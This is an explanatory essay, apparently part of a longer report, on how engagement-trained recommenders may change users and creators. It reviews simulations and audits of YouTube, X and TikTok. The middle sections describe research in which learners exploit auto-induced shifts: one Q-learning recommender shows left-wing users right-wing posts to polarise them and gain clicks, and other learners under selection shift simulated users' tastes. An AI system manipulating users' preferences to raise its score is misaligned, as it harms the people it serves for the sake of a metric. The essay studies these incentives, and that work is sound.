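But ranking may not be the main cause of this change. ScienceBlog reports on a study of seven platforms, with David Rand of Cornell University as senior author, which found that links to lower-quality news tend to get more likes and reshares than links to better news from the same account. This was also true on Mastodon, which shows posts in chronological order. Creators who chase engagement would have a reason to post lower-quality news even without an engagement-driven recommender. Ranking could still strengthen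 that incentive by showing popular posts to more people. To measure by how much, researchers would need to compare creators whose audiences have ranked feeds with similar creators whose audiences don't.

### What an auditor would have to examine

Suppose a recommender is twice as likely to show a provocative post as a calm one. In the first year, 20% of posts are provocative, and they fill 0.4/(0.4 + 0.8), or 33%, of the feed. Creators notice that provocative posts are shown more often, and they make more of them. In the second year, 40% of posts are provocative, and the same software gives them 0.8/(0.8 + 0.6), or 57%, of the feed.

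If creators are part of the system, the mechanism that produces posts has changed, which satisfies the loose reading. The strict reading also requires a new arrow, for instance because creators who used to ignore their engagement figures have started to respond to them. Whether the change satisfies even the loose reading depends on how the auditor describes the creators. If they have always followed the rule "make more of what did well last month", their mechanism has stayed the same and only its inputs have changed. The same is true of users who have always followed accounts they liked.

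If creators and users are outside the system, its environment has changed and the system hasn't. An auditor should then give the software the same test histories and the same pool of posts in both years. The factor of two comes out the same each time, so the auditor can correctly report that the recommender has not become more biased towards provocation. A regulator needs this result to decide whether the company changed something, but can learn little from it about what people see. An assurance from the first year that two thirds of the feed is calm would be badly out of date by the second. The auditor therefore has to repeat the test whenever the environment changes, even if the company hasn't touched the code.

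An auditor who includes users and creators has a much bigger job. The auditor must track the same users for months or years, record whom they follow and what they think, and sample what creators post, including posts that the system ranked low. The auditor also needs a comparison group that ranking hasn't affected, which is hard to find when the same creators post to everyone. Even a clear change in creators might have come from the news, another platform or their audience's tastes.

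The remedies also differ. An auditor who looks only at software might recommend removing the twofold advantage of provocative posts. In the second year, 40% of the feed would still be provocative, which is more than before the creators changed. Similarly, turning off X's algorithm leaves in place the follows that people added while it was on. Removing those effects would require changing the follow lists, and possibly what creators have learned to expect.

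## Do recommenders trained for engagement exploit changes in users?

Recommendations can change users without benefiting the recommender. In *Human Compatible*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell makes the stronger claim that the way for an algorithm to maximise clicks is to "change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable". A 2021 blog post, *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, quotes this passage and asks for evidence of it.

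The closest thing to direct evidence is a handful of simulations from 2020 to 2022, which are early work with small models. Because the researchers programmed the simulated users' psychology themselves, they could check whether a learning algorithm exploited it.

### Present, revealed and pursued incentives

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, coined the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for a change in a system's input data that the system's own outputs cause. A recommender can change what a given person clicks on. It can also change who uses the platform, for instance if inflammatory articles attract people with extreme views and put moderates off. A recommender scored on predicting clicks can therefore score higher because it has become better at predicting or because its users have become easier to predict.

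Such shifts aren't always bad. A good collision alarm makes drivers brake, so the crashes it predicts don't happen.

Krueger and colleagues separate three things that people tend to run together when they talk about incentives:

- An incentive is *present* if some behaviour would improve the learner's score.
- It is *revealed* if the learner would come to behave that way more often than by chance, given enough capacity and training. Otherwise it is hidden.
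- It is *pursued* if the learner actually behaves that way.

If some types of user are easier to predict than others, a recommender has an incentive to drive the rest away. A myopic learner gets no credit for doing so, however, so the incentive may stay hidden from it. Everitt and colleagues use diagrams to identify instrumental control incentives, but this analysis shows only whether an incentive is present, not whether it is hidden from the learner.

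It is hard to tell from a learner's behaviour whether an incentive is hidden. A learner may fail to pursue a revealed incentive because the incentive is too small, because there is too little data, or by chance. Krueger and colleagues therefore built two tiny environments, which they call unit tests, where a learner would almost certainly pursue any incentive revealed to it.

### Two unit tests

In one test, the learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers that both average zero. Its loss is the squared error, so its best guess in any single round is zero for both. But if it guesses more than 0.5 for one of them (the "lever"), the other number is exactly zero in the next round.

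If both numbers normally have a variance of 1, guessing zero for both gives an average squared error of 1 + 1 = 2 per round. A learner that always guesses just over 0.5 for the lever has an average squared error of about 1.25 on that number and, from the second round on, zero on the other. It deliberately predicts the lever badly to make the other number easier to predict. A learner passes the test if it keeps guessing zero.

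The other test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own past self. Each round it cooperates or defects, and its reward also depends on what it did in the round before:

| Previous round | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always adds 0.5 to the current round's reward and subtracts 1 from the next round's. An agent that always cooperates averages 0 per round, and one that always defects averages −0.5. Training gives the agent no credit for future rewards, so it should defect, and defecting passes the test.

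Ordinary learners passed both tests almost every time. Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop called population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best fifth and randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. With this loop, learners often failed the tests, especially in large populations with frequent selection, even though the performance measure was unchanged and each learner's own training was just as myopic.

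One reason is that selection covers a longer period than the learner's own training. An agent that cooperated earlier in the interval has a higher reward when the outer loop compares scores at the end. But agents also failed when selection took place after every round. Krueger and colleagues think this happens because cooperation is correlated between rounds. Agents that are cooperating now probably cooperated in the previous round too, so they score 0 while habitual defectors score −0.5, and selection copies the cooperators.

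To check this, they tested each explanation without the other. An outer loop that trained on total reward over the interval produced cooperation only when the interval was longer than one round, which fits the longer-period explanation. To test the correlation explanation, they used Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from experience, with no outer loop and no credit for future rewards. The agent learned to cooperate most of the time in 10 of 30 runs. This required a somewhat contrived start, in which the agent was given one invented memory of defecting and was treated as having just cooperated when the first round began. Without that start, it always learned to defect.

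Still, the Q-learning failures matter for recommenders because they resemble the blind learner's mistake. The Q-learner and the blind learner both average over a hidden state that their past choices have influenced, and end up with a policy that responds to those effects even though nothing rewards them for planning.

### Taking away the return on an investment

The proposed remedy, context swapping, rotates the learners through all the copies of the environment, one step at a time, instead of leaving each learner in its own copy. A learner that gives up some reward now to improve its environment will be in a different copy by the next step, so a competing learner gets the benefit. If there are more learners than steps between selections, no learner returns to a copy before the outer loop compares scores.

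In the unit tests, swapping brought failures down to nearly the level of ordinary learners. The worst exception was a population of ten with selection after every round, which still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Swapping also stopped the Q-learning agents from settling on cooperation.

### Drift in a simulated news feed

The same 2020 paper introduced the news simulation that Farquhar and colleagues later adapted, in which seeing a topic makes users more interested in it. The simulation's recommender is a neural network with one hidden layer, trained to predict which type of article each type of user will click on. Each visit by a type of user changes the loyalty of that type in proportion to their interest in the top article.

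A type's share of visits grows exponentially with its loyalty score, so a small lead can grow until one type makes most of the visits. With ten types, a type that scores 1 point above the rest makes 23% of the visits, and one that scores 5 points above makes 94%. Each visit adds at most 0.03 to the score, so a very interested type needs about 170 visits to build a 5-point lead. In the simulation, one type typically made up nearly the whole user base after a few hundred steps.

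Krueger and colleagues ran 20 learners at a time, each with its own copy of the same starting users. In one condition, the most accurate learners replaced the least accurate every ten steps, while in the other, no learners were replaced. They repeated the comparison 20 times with matched random seeds. When learners were replaced, accuracy improved faster, the user base and users' interests changed faster, and interests ended up further from where they began.

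Because accurate recommenders cause drift in this world anyway, comparing learners of equal accuracy is more informative than looking at drift alone. Above about 60% accuracy, the selected learners caused more drift than the others, which suggests that more of their accuracy came from having changed the users. Below that level they caused less drift, and Krueger and colleagues infer that only fairly strong learners pick up the incentive that selection reveals. The pattern held as long as the types of user started out about equally common and the mix of users shifted faster than their interests.

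Context swapping failed here. It did not significantly change the rate or extent of drift under selection, and it hampered the learners without an outer loop. The proposed explanation is that the copies become different, so what works in one is wrong for the next. That may be right, but the failure also leaves some doubt about how much of the extra drift came from an incentive. Farquhar and colleagues provide better evidence on this point, because drift slowed when they scored the learners as if tastes had never changed.

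### Predicting and penalising shifts in taste

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) compared myopic and long-horizon learners. Each simulated user's taste is represented as a direction on a circle and starts near 130°. At each step, users' tastes shift towards those they expect the feed to satisfy, a rule borrowed from economics. Users choose less randomly when their tastes are near 80° or 270°, so a recommender gets more engagement from users whose tastes have moved there.

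People's tastes change anyway, so the researchers needed a standard for which changes are acceptable. They used two rough ones, both based on the items that users chose under each policy. The first was how engaging those items would have been to users with their original tastes, and the second was how engaging they would have been to users who had spent the same time with a random recommender. A policy scores badly if its users find their choices engaging only because it has changed their tastes. The penalised versions of each learner were rewarded for both scores as well as for engagement.

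| Policy | Actual engagement | By original tastes | By tastes after random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Myopic, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-horizon, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon learner got 31% more engagement than the myopic one, from items that users would initially have found worthless. The myopic learner shifted users' tastes in the same direction, but much less, so removing credit for later clicks reduced the problem without eliminating it.

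The penalty reduced engagement by 30%, to less than the plain myopic learner achieved. Carroll and colleagues describe this as a slight loss, which seems an understatement, since a company could reasonably conclude that it would be better off with the myopic learner.

All these figures come from learners trained directly on the simulated users. A real company can't train an untested policy on the public and then observe people's true tastes, so the paper mainly proposes a way to predict a policy's effects in advance. Carroll and colleagues trained a model on 7,500 ten-step histories that recorded only the items offered and the one the user picked at each step. Using these histories and an assumed rule linking tastes to choices, the model learned to infer a user's tastes and how they would develop. To test a new policy, the model simulates a user's choice from the policy's first list, adds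 that choice to the history, and repeats the process with the next list. Its estimates of users' tastes were nearly as good as those of a method that knew the true rules.

It was less reliable for the policy that mattered most, the unpenalised long-horizon learner. It estimated that learner's two safety scores at 1.28 and 2.05, when the true values were −0.08 and −1.09. It still ranked the learner below the penalised one, so it would have been good enough for choosing between them, but anyone who relied on the scores themselves would have thought the unpenalised learner fairly harmless.

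The penalised learners also suggest a limit to the retraining test that Kenton and colleagues propose. To avoid changing people, a policy has to take account of how they change, so altering the user-response mechanism and retraining would probably alter these policies too. A policy that depends on that mechanism could therefore be exploiting users or protecting them.

### Showing people the other side first

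*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) describes the most striking strategy. Its recommender makes 30 recommendations to each user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. The paper models each user as three click probabilities, one per source. The five types of user are strong left, moderate left, centrist, moderate right and strong right. A strong left user, for example, starts with a 0.4 probability of clicking on left-wing posts and 0.1 for each of the other two kinds.

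Users change according to one rule. When left-wing users see a right-wing post, their probability of clicking on left-wing posts rises, up to a maximum of 0.75. The reverse holds for right-wing users, and centrists don't change. The rule draws on research from 2018, which found that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase polarisation.

A long-horizon learner might use this because it can increase total clicks. Suppose each right-wing post raises the strong left user's chance of clicking on left-wing posts by a tenth of its current value (an invented figure). Showing thirty left-wing posts brings 30 × 0.4 = 12 clicks, because the user's chance of clicking stays the same. If the recommender shows seven right-wing posts first, they bring only 7 × 0.1 = 0.7 clicks, but they raise the user's chance of clicking on left-wing posts to its maximum of 0.75. The other 23 posts then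 bring 23 × 0.75 = 17.25 clicks, for a total of about 18.

Kasirzadeh and Evans trained a Q-learning agent on users drawn at random from the five, then ran it 10,000 times with each user. For left-wing users, it mostly showed centrist and left-wing posts in the first quarter of the session, which let it infer which user it was serving. In the second quarter it mainly showed right-wing posts, although they got few clicks, and in the second half it switched to left-wing posts. For right-wing users, it followed the same pattern with left and right swapped. The agent showed the same three phases to users who weren't in its training, and it kept learning this strategy when the researchers retrained it.

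They say that a recommender *exploits* user tampering if its policy differs somewhere from the one that the same training would have produced in a world where recommendations didn't affect tastes. They infer exploitation from the agent's strategy, without training that second policy. The inference is convincing here, mainly because the agent simply recommended centrist posts to the centrist, the one user whose tastes recommendations couldn't change.

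They compared the trained agent with uniformly random recommendations and with a simple policy that recommended at random for the first ten posts and then stuck with whichever source had done best. The simple policy earned about as much as the trained agent. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying, because training produced manipulation when a policy without it would have done about as well. But the simple policy also had some of this effect, because a third of its ten random posts would come from the opposing side, which on the invented figure above raises the strong left user from 0.4 to about 0.53. So the result doesn't establish that a platform could stop polarising people without losing clicks.

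The researchers used a form of Q-learning that provably approaches the best policy. They avoided deep Q-learning, the neural-network version that industry would more likely use, because it might have missed that policy. The experiment therefore shows that manipulation is close to optimal in this world, but not whether a larger learner without that guarantee would find it.

In a follow-up thesis, *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, Sparr (2022) gave agents rewards designed to encourage them to manipulate simulated users' politics. Sparr states that the thesis isn't meant to prove that real platforms do this, or even that current systems could.

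### From simulated users to real ones

In all of these simulations, users change because the researchers wrote a rule that makes them change. Krueger and colleagues stress that they built the shift into their simulated news feed, and that their finding is that selection increases it. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they chose a set-up in which a long-horizon learner would act on its incentive, and that not every real setting will be like this. If real users' tastes barely respond to recommendations, or respond in ways that don't produce clicks, the same learners would have little or nothing to exploit.

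Most measured effects of exposure on real users' opinions are small, which is fairly discouraging for Russell's claim. A change in what users know can also be mistaken for a change in taste. *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?* gives the example of introducing someone to a YouTube channel they hadn't come across. They become more likely to click on its later videos, and so more predictable, but they may want exactly what they wanted before. A long-horizon learner could benefit from making such introductions, which most people would consider good service.

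The most manipulative policies above came from long-horizon learners, but the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* describes nearly all social media feeds as ranking mainly by predicted immediate engagement. Platforms have long-term goals, but there is no good way to measure how showing a particular post affects them. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022), a survey with co-authors from Meta, Google and Spotify, also lists optimisation for long-term outcomes as an open problem. However, Carroll and colleagues describe long-horizon training as a growing trend, with notable work by YouTube and Meta, so some large recommenders may no longer be myopic.

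Newer simulations, such as the 2026 one by Barlacchi and colleagues, mostly measure how concentrated consumption becomes, so they don't settle whether a learner exploits changes in users. The closest 2026 work is a field experiment, *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, in which a feed changed because the system learned from real users' responses to a temporary intervention.

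### Launch decisions as an outer loop

Even if a platform's recommender is purely myopic, its staff might act as an outer loop by launching whichever variant wins a randomised trial (A/B test). *Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users* (2024) quotes two authors who describe this routine at Netflix. Krueger and colleagues' result is about training algorithms, so applying it to companies is an inference, but a small example suggests that it could hold there too.

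In the two-item recommender with *h* at 0.5, both variants in the test show changed users the provocative item. Variant C always shows unchanged users the calm item, while variant P shows them the provocative item on their first visit and the calm item after that.

C wins a one-visit test by 0.5 clicks to 0.4, but P wins a two-visit test by 1.1 to 1.0. P needn't come from a learner that was credited for later clicks, since an engineer could have written its rule for some unrelated reason. If the company keeps the winner of a two-visit test, it makes the choice the planner would have made.

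The nearest published argument is about chatbots. *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users*, a post from late 2025, points out that launching only the updates that raise user retention would be a form of evolution if the updates were random mutations. The author thinks this selection is weak, because each test yields a single yes or no, and doubts that it has shaped chatbots much so far. Selection was much stronger in the news simulation, where each round discarded 4 of 20 learners, with 4,845 possible outcomes, and a new round came every ten steps.

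Selection also works only on the differences between variants. Population-based training copies the network's parameters directly, so it can favour any accidental quirk that changes users in a way that increases engagement. A company choosing between two button designs has no such quirks to select, but one choosing between two retrained ranking models might.

The length of the test also matters, and longer tests aren't always worse for users. sysdesign-wiki, a secondary source, quotes an April 2026 Pinterest post about an experiment that removed the part of its system that keeps the home feed varied. Saves rose on the first day, but the effect was negative by the second week, so a one-day test would have given Pinterest reason to launch the more repetitive feed. Longer tests can detect this kind of fatigue, but they also allow more time for gains from changes in users to appear in the results.

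A small test can miss such gains. Zheng and Zhao (2025), both from the games platform Roblox, warn in *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments* that companies judge new models on data that the existing system has shaped, or try them on only a small group. Suppose a company runs the blind learner and, as a test, shows the provocative item once to 1% of its users. With *h* at 0.5, half of that group changes. In the pooled logs, the item's expected click rate rises from 0.4 to 0.4025, so the learner still ranks the calm item first after retraining. If the company had shown the provocative item to everybody, the rate would have been 0.65 and the learner would have switched to it.

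If launch tests do act as an outer loop, companies can apply a version of context swapping by reassigning users to variants at random before each visit. In the example with C and P, half of all users get P first and half of those change, so a quarter of the users in each group have changed by the second visit. Both variants then average 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.6 clicks on that visit, and over the two visits C averages 1.1 clicks to P's 1.0. P still changes users, but the extra clicks from those users are now split evenly between the variants and no longer give P an advantage in the test.

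With swapping, the company can no longer tell which variant keeps people coming back. This is a serious drawback because, as Cunningham argues, platforms care more about retention than engagement. Swapping also may not work on a real feed, since it did not slow the drift in the news simulation.

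## What audits of YouTube, X and TikTok reveal

Outsiders studying YouTube, X and TikTok cannot look up users' tastes or retrain the recommender, as researchers can with a simulated feed. They rely instead on audits, which study a platform's recommendations through test accounts or feeds that users share. An auditor can intervene on the system's record of a user by changing what a test account has watched or liked, then observe how its feed changes. But the auditor cannot control the prediction model, the weights or the supply of posts.

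### Separating the viewer from the recommender on YouTube

If a test account with a far-right viewing history follows YouTube's suggestions to fairly partisan videos, those suggestions could still be milder than what the person whose history it copied would have chosen. Studies that track real viewers have the opposite problem, because they record what people clicked on but not what YouTube offered them.

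Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024) combined the two approaches in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube’s recommender system using counterfactual bots*. They selected 125 viewing histories, each 120 videos long, from a panel of 87,988 Americans whose desktop browsing the company Nielsen recorded between October 2021 and December 2022. Of these histories, 32 were mostly centrist and 93 contained varying amounts of far-right content.

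For each history, four logged-in bots watched the first 60 videos in the original order, so YouTube had the same evidence about all four. One of them, the control, then watched the real person's next 60 videos. The other three followed rules instead. One always took the top video in the sidebar, one took a random sidebar video, and one took a random video from the homepage.

Hosseinmardi and colleagues gave each channel a partisan score, with centrist channels near zero and right-wing ones above it. Suppose the last 60 videos average 0.16 for the control bot and 0.10 for the bot that takes the top sidebar video. They call the 0.06 difference the user's preference, because the two bots had identical histories and differed only in who chose the next videos. An auditor with only the sidebar bot would attribute the whole 0.10 to YouTube.

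In the experiment, the bots that followed recommendations watched less partisan videos, on average, than the control bots. The baseline gap was 0.016 for random sidebar videos, 0.029 for the top sidebar video and 0.047 for homepage videos, on a scale where the standard deviation is 0.08. Each far-right video among the first 60 widened the gap by 0.002 or 0.003, so twenty of them would add at least 0.04. The gap did not change as the bots watched more videos.

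The same design helps explain why, as earlier research had found, people who watch a few highly partisan videos in quick succession tend to watch more of them afterwards. Such a burst was mostly a sign that the viewer was already moving towards such videos, rather than a trigger that YouTube overreacted to. Real viewers went on to more partisan videos than bots with exactly the same burst in their histories.

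Another experiment measured how quickly YouTube's recommendations stop reflecting a viewer's old habits. Bots copied 44 viewers with medium or high far-right consumption, for either 30 or 120 videos, and then switched to the history of a centrist viewer. Within about 30 videos of the switch, the sidebar was indistinguishable from a centrist's, regardless of the length of the earlier history. For bots with the shorter history, the homepage also became neutral on average after about 30 videos, but a few far-right videos were still appearing after 90. The homepage changed more slowly for bots with the longer history.

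The length of the old viewing habit affects the homepage but has no detectable effect on how fast the sidebar changes, so these two parts of the site have different dependencies in a causal graph. Each run compressed several months of viewing into two or three days, so the policy presumably stayed the same while the data changed. The experiment therefore can't show whether the dependencies were the same a year earlier.

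The gap between what viewers chose and what YouTube suggested may also partly reflect the recommender's influence on their preferences. The real viewers chose their videos while seeing YouTube's recommendations, and many had probably used the site for years. Suppose those years had given someone a taste for far-right videos, and YouTube then toned down its recommendations. That person would now choose more partisan videos than YouTube suggests, and the method would attribute the entire gap to the person's preferences, even though the recommender had helped create them.

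This possibility is hard to dismiss, because YouTube made large changes in 2019 and claimed the changes cut viewing of "borderline content and harmful misinformation" by 50 to 70%. Hosseinmardi and colleagues ran their bots in early 2023 and restrict their conclusions to the period after 2019. They can't test the earlier claims that YouTube radicalised people, because nobody outside the company can recreate the old system. Their results are good evidence that the later recommender doesn't generally push viewers towards extremes, but they don't show how those viewers acquired their tastes.

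### Engagement and stated preferences on X

X offers both an algorithmic and a chronological feed, so auditors can compare the two. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) did this for 806 American users between 11 and 27 February 2023, when the platform was still Twitter. A browser extension copied the first ten tweets that the algorithm would have shown each user. The researchers also retrieved the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed, then asked the user about all the tweets in random order.

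The table gives the algorithm's effects relative to the chronological feed, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Effect of the algorithm |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility to a political out-group | +0.24 |
| Reader's view of the other side | −0.17 |
| Reader wants tweets like this, all tweets | +0.06 |
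| Reader wants tweets like this, political tweets | −0.18 |

People slightly preferred the algorithm's tweets overall, but not its political ones. Milli and colleagues re-ranked the roughly twenty tweets each person rated by whether that person wanted to see more like them. The new top ten were less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's, though mainly because they included fewer tweets from the other side. So a different objective would have produced a different feed from the same tweets on the same day. A recommender that ranks by predicted engagement could favour angry tweets from its first day in use, without any gradual change.

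The comparison probably leaves out part of the algorithm's total effect. Milli and colleagues point out that past recommendations can influence whom people follow and what creators post, and both determine what appears in the chronological feed. Gauthier and colleagues later found that switching to X's algorithm changes follow lists.

Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, compared users' X feeds with the values they say they hold. They recruited 715 American users in September and October 2024 and used a list of 19 basic values, including tradition and caring. A language model labelled the values expressed in each post. The researchers then estimated which values made a post from an account the participant followed more likely to appear in the For You feed.

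They ranked the 19 values by their importance to each participant and compared that ranking with several others. A correlation of 1 would mean the same order, and −1 the reverse order. Posts from accounts that people followed matched their values moderately well, at 0.30 for both parties. The other comparisons were less uniform:

| Compared with people's own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
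| Values the algorithm promoted | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Values in posts they liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Values in posts they reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Values in posts they replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

A preregistered replication again found a negative correlation between what the algorithm promoted and what Democrats valued (−0.20), but a slightly positive one for Republicans (0.04). Epstein and colleagues seem to compare everyone with one list of promoted values, in which rule conformity, security and tradition rank highest. A feed that promoted those values equally to everybody would suit Republicans better, so the gap between the parties doesn't necessarily mean that X treats Democrats differently.

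### How rare replies could steer a feed

Epstein and colleagues propose that replies matter, despite making up only 6.8% of the engagement they recorded, because X weights them heavily. In the 2023 code, a reply counted up to 27 times as much as a like. People reply to posts they disagree with, and the algorithm learns from the replies and shows them more such posts, which brings more replies.

By a rough calculation, replies could account for about 66% of the total score despite making up only 6.8% of engagements. This assumes that the system's predictions match what people do, and it treats every other engagement as a like. If a like counts as 1 and a reply as 27, then out of 100 engagements replies contribute 6.8 × 27 = 183.6 to the scores and likes contribute 93.2. With the August 2026 weights, where a reply counts for 10 times as much as a like, replies account for about 42%.

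The study offers less support for the feedback loop than for the mismatch between feeds and values. It tracked engagement for 24 hours after collecting the feeds, so it can't show that earlier replies changed what people saw. The reply figures also rest on little data. The analysis had 961 labelled engagements from 149 people, and if the 6.8% refers to those, only about 65 were replies. Epstein and colleagues say researchers still need to test the mechanism causally.

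The day after the paper appeared in August 2026, Nikita Bier, by then X's former head of product, responded that its finding was no longer true. In his explanation of the boost for friends' posts, quoted earlier, he conceded that angry replies had been causing people to see more ragebait. Because he knew the system, his statement gives some support to the step that the study couldn't observe. It doesn't show whether the replies had this effect through each user's own history, through retraining on everyone's replies, or both.

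According to Engadget, X hadn't formally responded, but Bier said that ragebait had fallen by an order of magnitude. Outsiders would need a new audit to check that figure. If it is right, the fall came from an edit by engineers, not from training on more engagement.

A repeat of the study might well find a less hostile feed, but it would be hard to confirm that the boost was responsible. Since autumn 2024, X has also rebuilt its ranking system and published a lower reply weight, and its users and creators have had two years to change.

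### New accounts every week on TikTok

For *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*, Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2026) repeated the same short test for 27 weeks, from 30 April to 11 November 2024, whereas most audits of a live platform measure it only once. Each week they created 21 accounts with locations set to New York, Texas or Georgia. An account spent one day watching up to 400 videos from Democratic or Republican creators, then six days watching the videos in its For You feed. Some of the Georgia accounts skipped the political videos.

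The researchers completed 323 of 567 planned runs and collected 284,093 recommendations. Three language models classified the videos that had English transcripts, which accounted for about a quarter of the recommendations. Accounts seeded with Republican videos received about 11.5% more content favourable to their own side than accounts seeded with Democratic videos did. The Democratic accounts received about 7.5% more content favourable to the other side than the Republican accounts did.

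Most of that cross-party difference came from videos attacking the account's own party. Democratic accounts saw anti-Democratic videos at a rate of 14.2%, while Republican accounts saw anti-Republican videos at a rate of 5.8%. The rates for videos supporting the other party were similar, at 2.9% for Democratic accounts and 2.3% for Republican accounts.

A skewed supply of videos could skew the feed even if the software favoured no party. Ibrahim and colleagues tested one version of this explanation with 48 models that based recommendations on visible measures such as likes, comments and follower counts. The real skew was substantially larger than those models predicted. However, TikTok also has engagement data that outsiders can't see, and the researchers conclude that they can't tell whether algorithmic rules, content supply or something else caused the skew.

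The seed videos are another possible cause. Of the 12 Democratic source accounts, 8 belonged to office holders, while the Republican ones more often belonged to independent creators, so TikTok may have responded to the type of creator as well as the party. The researchers accept in their own account of the project, *Auditing TikTok’s Algorithm During the Most Consequential Election of Our Lives*, that the real supply of partisan content is uneven and that their experiment reflected some of the imbalance.

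The repeated tests are more informative about change than the overall skew is. As the election approached, both kinds of account received more content favourable to their own side. Every account was new and lasted only a week, so the trend can't be explained by lengthening histories, as it might be if the same accounts had been running since April.

TikTok might have retrained its model or edited its rules. Creators might have posted more partisan videos, or other users might have become more interested in them. The seed videos may also have changed, because the researchers kept the same source creators but not necessarily the same videos. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that voters' tastes may have polarised as the election neared, and add that they can't determine whether TikTok itself changed anything.

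### The objection to fake accounts

TikTok dismissed the study as an "artificial experiment with fake accounts" that doesn't reflect how people use the app. In the statement, which Truthout reproduces, the company added that people shape their feeds with more than a dozen tools that the researchers seemed unaware of. (Truthout also misreports a result. It has Democratic accounts seeing more Republican posts than Democratic ones, whereas the 7.5% compares them with Republican accounts.)

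The objection reasonably limits how far the numbers apply. The accounts all claimed to be aged 22 to 24 and followed a script for a week, so we can learn little from them about someone who has used TikTok for five years. Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge this. But the Republican accounts were just as fake as the Democratic ones, so artificial behaviour alone doesn't explain why their feeds differed.

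Zakon.kz's *Алгоритмы TikTok подвергли критике после эксперимента с подростковыми аккаунтами* summarises a WIRED report on a smaller test. Researchers registered six TikTok accounts as 13-year-olds, simulated an interest in exercise and appearance, and examined 6,781 recommended posts. In the second hour, the accounts received 19 times as many recommendations related to suicide and self-harm as in the first. TikTok made a similar objection to this test, saying it didn't reflect how teenagers behave in the app.

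A rise within two hours most likely comes from new data in each account's history, though a platform that retrains continuously could also be updating its model. The rise is therefore evidence of how strongly the feed responded to those accounts, and it could happen without any change in the recommender's structure.

Auditors can also study the tools TikTok mentions. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026) describes a way to copy test accounts from the same initial run and give each copy a different feed control. As with the YouTube bots, the copies start with the same history, so any later difference beyond random variation should come from the control. According to the paper, a control can have a detectable effect and still do less than users expect. Some TikTok users, for instance, report that pressing "Not Interested" doesn't stop the app from recommending more of the same.

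### What changes when an audit is repeated

An auditor can follow one account over time or repeat a test with new accounts. *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026) follows the same accounts over time. The accounts watch 25 videos on a topic in one day, wait a day for TikTok to respond, and then use the For You feed for 15 days. This is closer to ordinary use than a one-week test. But each account's history grows throughout, and TikTok may change its system in the meantime, so either could be the cause if the feed changes on day ten.

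Repeating a test with new accounts removes the problem of growing account histories, but the interval between tests can be long. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) reimplemented earlier audits and reran them after three years. The work took roughly nine person-months over five months. The findings had changed significantly, and the paper concludes that one-off audits are valid only in the short term. It recommends long-running audits on several platforms to help distinguish changes in content from changes in policies and algorithms.

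The rerun also exposed a problem with the tests themselves. TikTok's recommender may not have taken likes and follows into account in some tests, according to the data TikTok held on the researchers' accounts, which they obtained under European privacy law. Following someone on the website didn't seem to work even for accounts that weren't bots. By contrast, *AutoLike* (2025) cites an earlier analysis of TikTok data which found that 30 to 50% of videos were personalised, and that liking and following had the strongest effects.

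When an auditor finds that likes no longer affect the feed, the recommender may have stopped responding to likes, or the test account's likes may never have reached it. The causal graph has lost the arrow from likes to the feed only in the first case. In the second, the auditor failed to carry out the intervention, so the result doesn't show whether likes have an effect. Auditors can distinguish the two by checking the platform's own record of the account.

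Platforms can also end a repeated audit. Ibrahim and colleagues stopped theirs on 11 November because TikTok increased its bot detection, so they couldn't check whether the skew persisted after the election.

The X studies also differ in what they measured. Milli and colleagues measured anger and partisanship in early 2023, using a chronological feed as the baseline. Epstein and colleagues measured basic values in posts from followed accounts in late 2024. Engagement and stated preferences diverged in both studies, but comparing the results doesn't show whether the divergence had grown.

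### Telling retraining from an edit

Even a perfectly repeated audit would leave a more basic ambiguity. In the earlier example with a reply weight of 5, the claim about cyclists scored 0.175 and the holiday photograph scored 0.15. Suppose an auditor repeats the test six months later with the same test history and the same two posts, and the photograph now ranks first.

Retraining could have lowered the claim's predicted chance of a reply from 0.03 to 0.02. The claim would then score 0.5 × 0.05 + 5 × 0.02 = 0.125, less than the photograph. Or engineers could have reduced the reply weight to 3:

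- The photograph scores 0.5 × 0.20 + 3 × 0.01 = 0.13
- The claim scores 0.5 × 0.05 + 3 × 0.03 = 0.115

The auditor sees the photograph above the claim whether engineers cut the reply weight or retraining lowered the reply predictions. Testing thousands of posts might help, because retraining usually changes some predictions more than others. But the score uses the weight multiplied by the predicted probability, and the auditor can't see the two separately in the feed. If retraining multiplied every reply prediction by 0.6, every post would get the same score as if engineers had cut the weight from 5 to 3.

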